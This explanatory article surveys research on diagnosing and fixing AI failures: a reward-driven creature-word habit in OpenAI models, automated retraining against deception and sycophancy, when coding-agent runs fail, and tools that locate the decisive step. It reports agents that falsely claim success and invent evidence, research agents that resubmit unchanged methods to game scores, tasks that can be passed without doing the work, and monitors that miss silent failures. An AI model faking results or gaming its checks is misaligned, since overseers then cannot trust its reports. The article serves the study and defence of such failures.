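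1. They checked which users saw the creatures. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and one of the choices was called Nerdy. It accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of "goblin" mentions, which makes its rate per response nearly 80 times that of all other responses.
2. They examined the *rewards* used in training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The researchers used the coding agent Codex to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.
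3. They measured whether the habit had spread. Over the course of training, mentions increased when the model had the Nerdy instructions, and by nearly the same proportion when it did not.

A slight preference in a reward can have a large effect because training applies it repeatedly. If each round raised the odds of a creature word by only a fifth, 20 rounds would raise them 38-fold. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, which can pass a habit on. The researchers found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers for GPT-5.5. They identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same pattern, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

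There is direct evidence that the reward favoured creatures, but the evidence that it caused the wider habit is weaker, consisting mainly of two rates that rose together. Retraining the same model without the reward would be a stricter test, but it would be expensive, and OpenAI does not describe doing it.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the researchers found the cause, so it had the habit even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress mentions of creatures.

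This kind of instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so it works only where developers include it. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it for people who want the goblin references back. An instruction can also have side effects, as Claude Code's word limit did. But developers can add or remove one quickly because they don't have to train anything. Removing the reward deals with the cause, but only in models the company trains afterwards.

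### How far retraining can remove a known failure

Developers can also train an existing model further to correct a particular fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) measured how well this works when AI agents design the training. They chose ten failures, including deception, claims that a source does not support, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The models to be repaired were small and freely available, with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and improved them for up to 48 hours. Each method was limited to about half an hour on one processor.

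For every safety test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 60 to 70 percent has closed a quarter of the gap to 100 percent. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test.

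For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In conversations where another model tried to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better in almost every comparison. But the methods did not eliminate the failures. In experiments on sycophancy, for example, the full set-up closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap. When the agents trained against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

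Retraining also had unintended effects. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Training one model not to exploit flaws in its scoring lowered its score on school mathematics by 10 points. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but with only 200 or 300 questions per test, they could not reliably detect a loss smaller than about 11 to 13 points. An engineer who changes a line in the shop's payment program can search for the other code that uses it, but nobody can list everything that depends on a given weight. Developers therefore have to test the retrained model broadly and may still miss what got worse.

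The method has had one early trial on a leading commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, aimed at all ten failures together. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt scored 65 percent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. That attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. The unfinished version had already received some safety training, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

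Developers can train against a failure in this way only if they can measure it, and nobody had a test for goblins until people noticed them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly warns that when AI does safety research and people find the results hard to judge, the work may look convincing but contain undetected systematic errors. Developers may then wrongly believe that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing the tests in advance, and they accept that their results may not extend to problems without such tests. Even with fixed tests, their monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

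### Where an agent's run goes wrong

In a long task, an agent can fail because of one early decision whose effects appear much later. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,794 runs by coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, of which 1,184 had failed. The agents combined three kinds of agent software with seven models, all released in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on each run, and two people then checked the failed runs independently and marked when each stage of the failure began:

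| Stage of a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| The agent makes the error that decides the outcome | 7 |
| The agent passes the last point from which it might have recovered | about 12 |
| A first sign of trouble appears | about 16 |
| The run ends | 27 |

In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent treated the lack of output as success. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and saw its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project's history. A developer who started from that message might look for a fault in the last few commands, although the original failure happened 21 steps earlier.

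In half of the failed runs, the agent had at most one step to correct the deciding error before the point of no return, but in 239 it had more than ten. The point of no return is judged in hindsight, because a run counts as beyond recovery if the agent never in fact recovered.

In 57.9 percent of the failures, the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common single cause, at 30.7 percent, was an assumption about the task or the computer that the agent never checked. A lack of knowledge or ability accounted for 32.8 percent.

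Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could warn of failure during a run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the record up to a certain step, without the outcome, and judged whether the run was already lost. It identified 18.2 percent of the lost runs when given only the task's name and 28.8 percent when also given the task's main requirements. It rarely gave a warning while the agent could still recover. The silent failures are difficult for such a monitor to detect because each action looks reasonable unless the monitor has been given the agent's goal.

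An agent's own report of its run is unreliable. In 26 percent of the failed runs, the agent claimed success and invented evidence for it, usually after the run could no longer be saved. Errors alone did not distinguish successful runs from failed ones, since 71 percent of the successful runs had recovered from at least one. Agents reacted to a sign of trouble in 92 percent of the successful runs, but in only 37 percent of the failed runs while recovery was still possible. Newer models succeed more often, and the timing of their failures may differ.

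### Finding the decisive step automatically

Reading these records takes a lot of time, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task an exact form. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ be the original run, and τₜ the same run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake at step t is a *decisive error* if

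Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts spent 84 hours in total identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure, choosing the earliest step if several qualified. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first answers. When language models were given the same task, the best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2 percent of the time.

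The definition is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. An engineer who corrects one line of a program can replay a recorded failure and see whether it disappears. An agent that continues after someone corrects its mistake may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose the correction raises the chance of success from 40 to 60 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting that difference would require about 95 runs with the correction and 95 without it. The experts instead judged from the records what would probably have happened.

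Accuracy has risen considerably since. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the right agent in 72.3 percent of the 184 failures and the exact step in 52.7 percent, apparently the best results so far on the full collection. Its program first works out which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows each suspicious result back to its source. In one case, several agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings. One agent found a correct ranking at step 12, but another left out the film in tenth place when it compared the lists at step 16, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The program correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

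Other researchers have trained small, fast programs on failures whose cause is known. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, used a language model's internal activity as the input, while Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, used the words and word fragments in each step. All three methods did much better when researchers had planted the error deliberately:

| Method | Exact step found, planted errors | Exact step found, natural failures |
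|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 80.3% | 52.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | 91.4% | 41.6% |
| Duan and colleagues | 90.9% | 27.1% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the 27.1 percent comes from a different and harder collection of natural failures. Run length also accounts for part of the gap between the columns. The runs with planted errors averaged about six steps, and a random guess was right 31 percent of the time. Runs in the harder collection averaged 27 steps, and a random guess was right 9 percent of the time.

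Planted errors may also leave recognisable traces. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words, their program still found 86.8 percent of the planted errors. But on agent software missing from its training data, it found only 49.0 percent, no better than always choosing the last step (49.4 percent). Developers who use such a tool on their own agents should therefore expect results closer to those for natural failures. An approximate answer can still save time. Deng and colleagues' program came within three steps of the decisive error in 71.7 percent of the natural failures.

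### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability research studies the calculations inside a model instead of only its answers. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, used it to examine why models are poor at finding the step that caused a failure. As a model reads the record of a run, each step produces a long list of numbers inside it, called activations. The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that turns this list into a score:

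s = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations for one step, and training fits w and b to runs whose faulty step is known. The probe predicts that the step with the highest score is the faulty one.

With Qwen 7B, a small model from Alibaba, the probe found the faulty step in 47.6 percent of the shorter runs from Who&When. When the researchers asked the model itself, the best of three ways of asking found the step in 14.3 percent of these runs. They conclude that the model contains information about the error that does not appear in its answers. They then located the parts of the model that concentrate on the faulty step and used the signal from those parts to influence the parts that produce the answer. This raised the accuracy of the model's answers to 30.2 percent.

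Some of the probe's advantage may come from its training on labelled failures, which the model did not have. The test was also small, with the probe correct on 30 of 63 cases and the model on 9. Much larger models did as well as the probe when simply asked. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.4 percent of the steps and Claude Opus 5 found 50.8 percent.

A probe gives developers a second source of evidence, independent of what the model writes. It can identify the step where a mistake occurred, but it does not explain the mistake. Interpretability can sometimes also help with the repair. To counter jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, the agents studied by Chen and colleagues combined ordinary retraining with a direct edit to the internal pattern that governs whether the model refuses.

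### Testing whether the diagnosis is right

Developers who know which step went wrong still need to know whether the agent is likely to repeat the mistake. Standard categories of failure are often too broad to help. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of models and agent software. In a subset of 961, the fixed category "incomplete" contained 264 failures. When the paper's software grouped failures by cause, those 264 were spread across 163 groups.

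If a report is missing, for example, the agent may have done the calculation but stopped before saving the result, tried to save the file and failed, or planned the work and never started. Each of these problems needs a different fix.

The figure of 163 depends partly on how alike two failures must be to share a group. Without one of the software's similarity rules, all 961 failures formed 23 groups instead of 505. Two people checked the descriptions for 30 failures and, on average, accepted 90 percent of those the software had assigned and rejected 83.3 percent of similar ones taken from other groups.

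To test a proposed cause, ProbeAgent builds *sibling tasks*, which keep the condition that supposedly triggered the mistake and change the rest. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling might ask it to search a database and save the result in another format. The same agent then attempts the siblings. If there are at least three and the mistake recurs in at least two thirds of them, Huang and colleagues treat it as a general habit of the agent.

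They tested 119 explanations in this way:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Mistake recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings | 20 |
| Mistake recurred in fewer | 26 |
| Mistake recurred in none | 48 |
| Too few siblings to judge | 25 |

An explanation that fits one run may predict poorly what the agent will do next. But a mistake that does not recur may still be one the agent makes occasionally. If an agent makes a mistake in one attempt out of five, there is a 13 percent chance that it will not appear in nine attempts, three at each of three similar tasks.

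The tests themselves also need debugging. ProbeAgent's software made 1,451 attempts to build a task. Automatic checks, such as whether a known correct solution passed, rejected 349 of them. A separate AI reviewer then rejected 638 of the remaining 1,102. The most common problem was that an agent could pass without doing the work.
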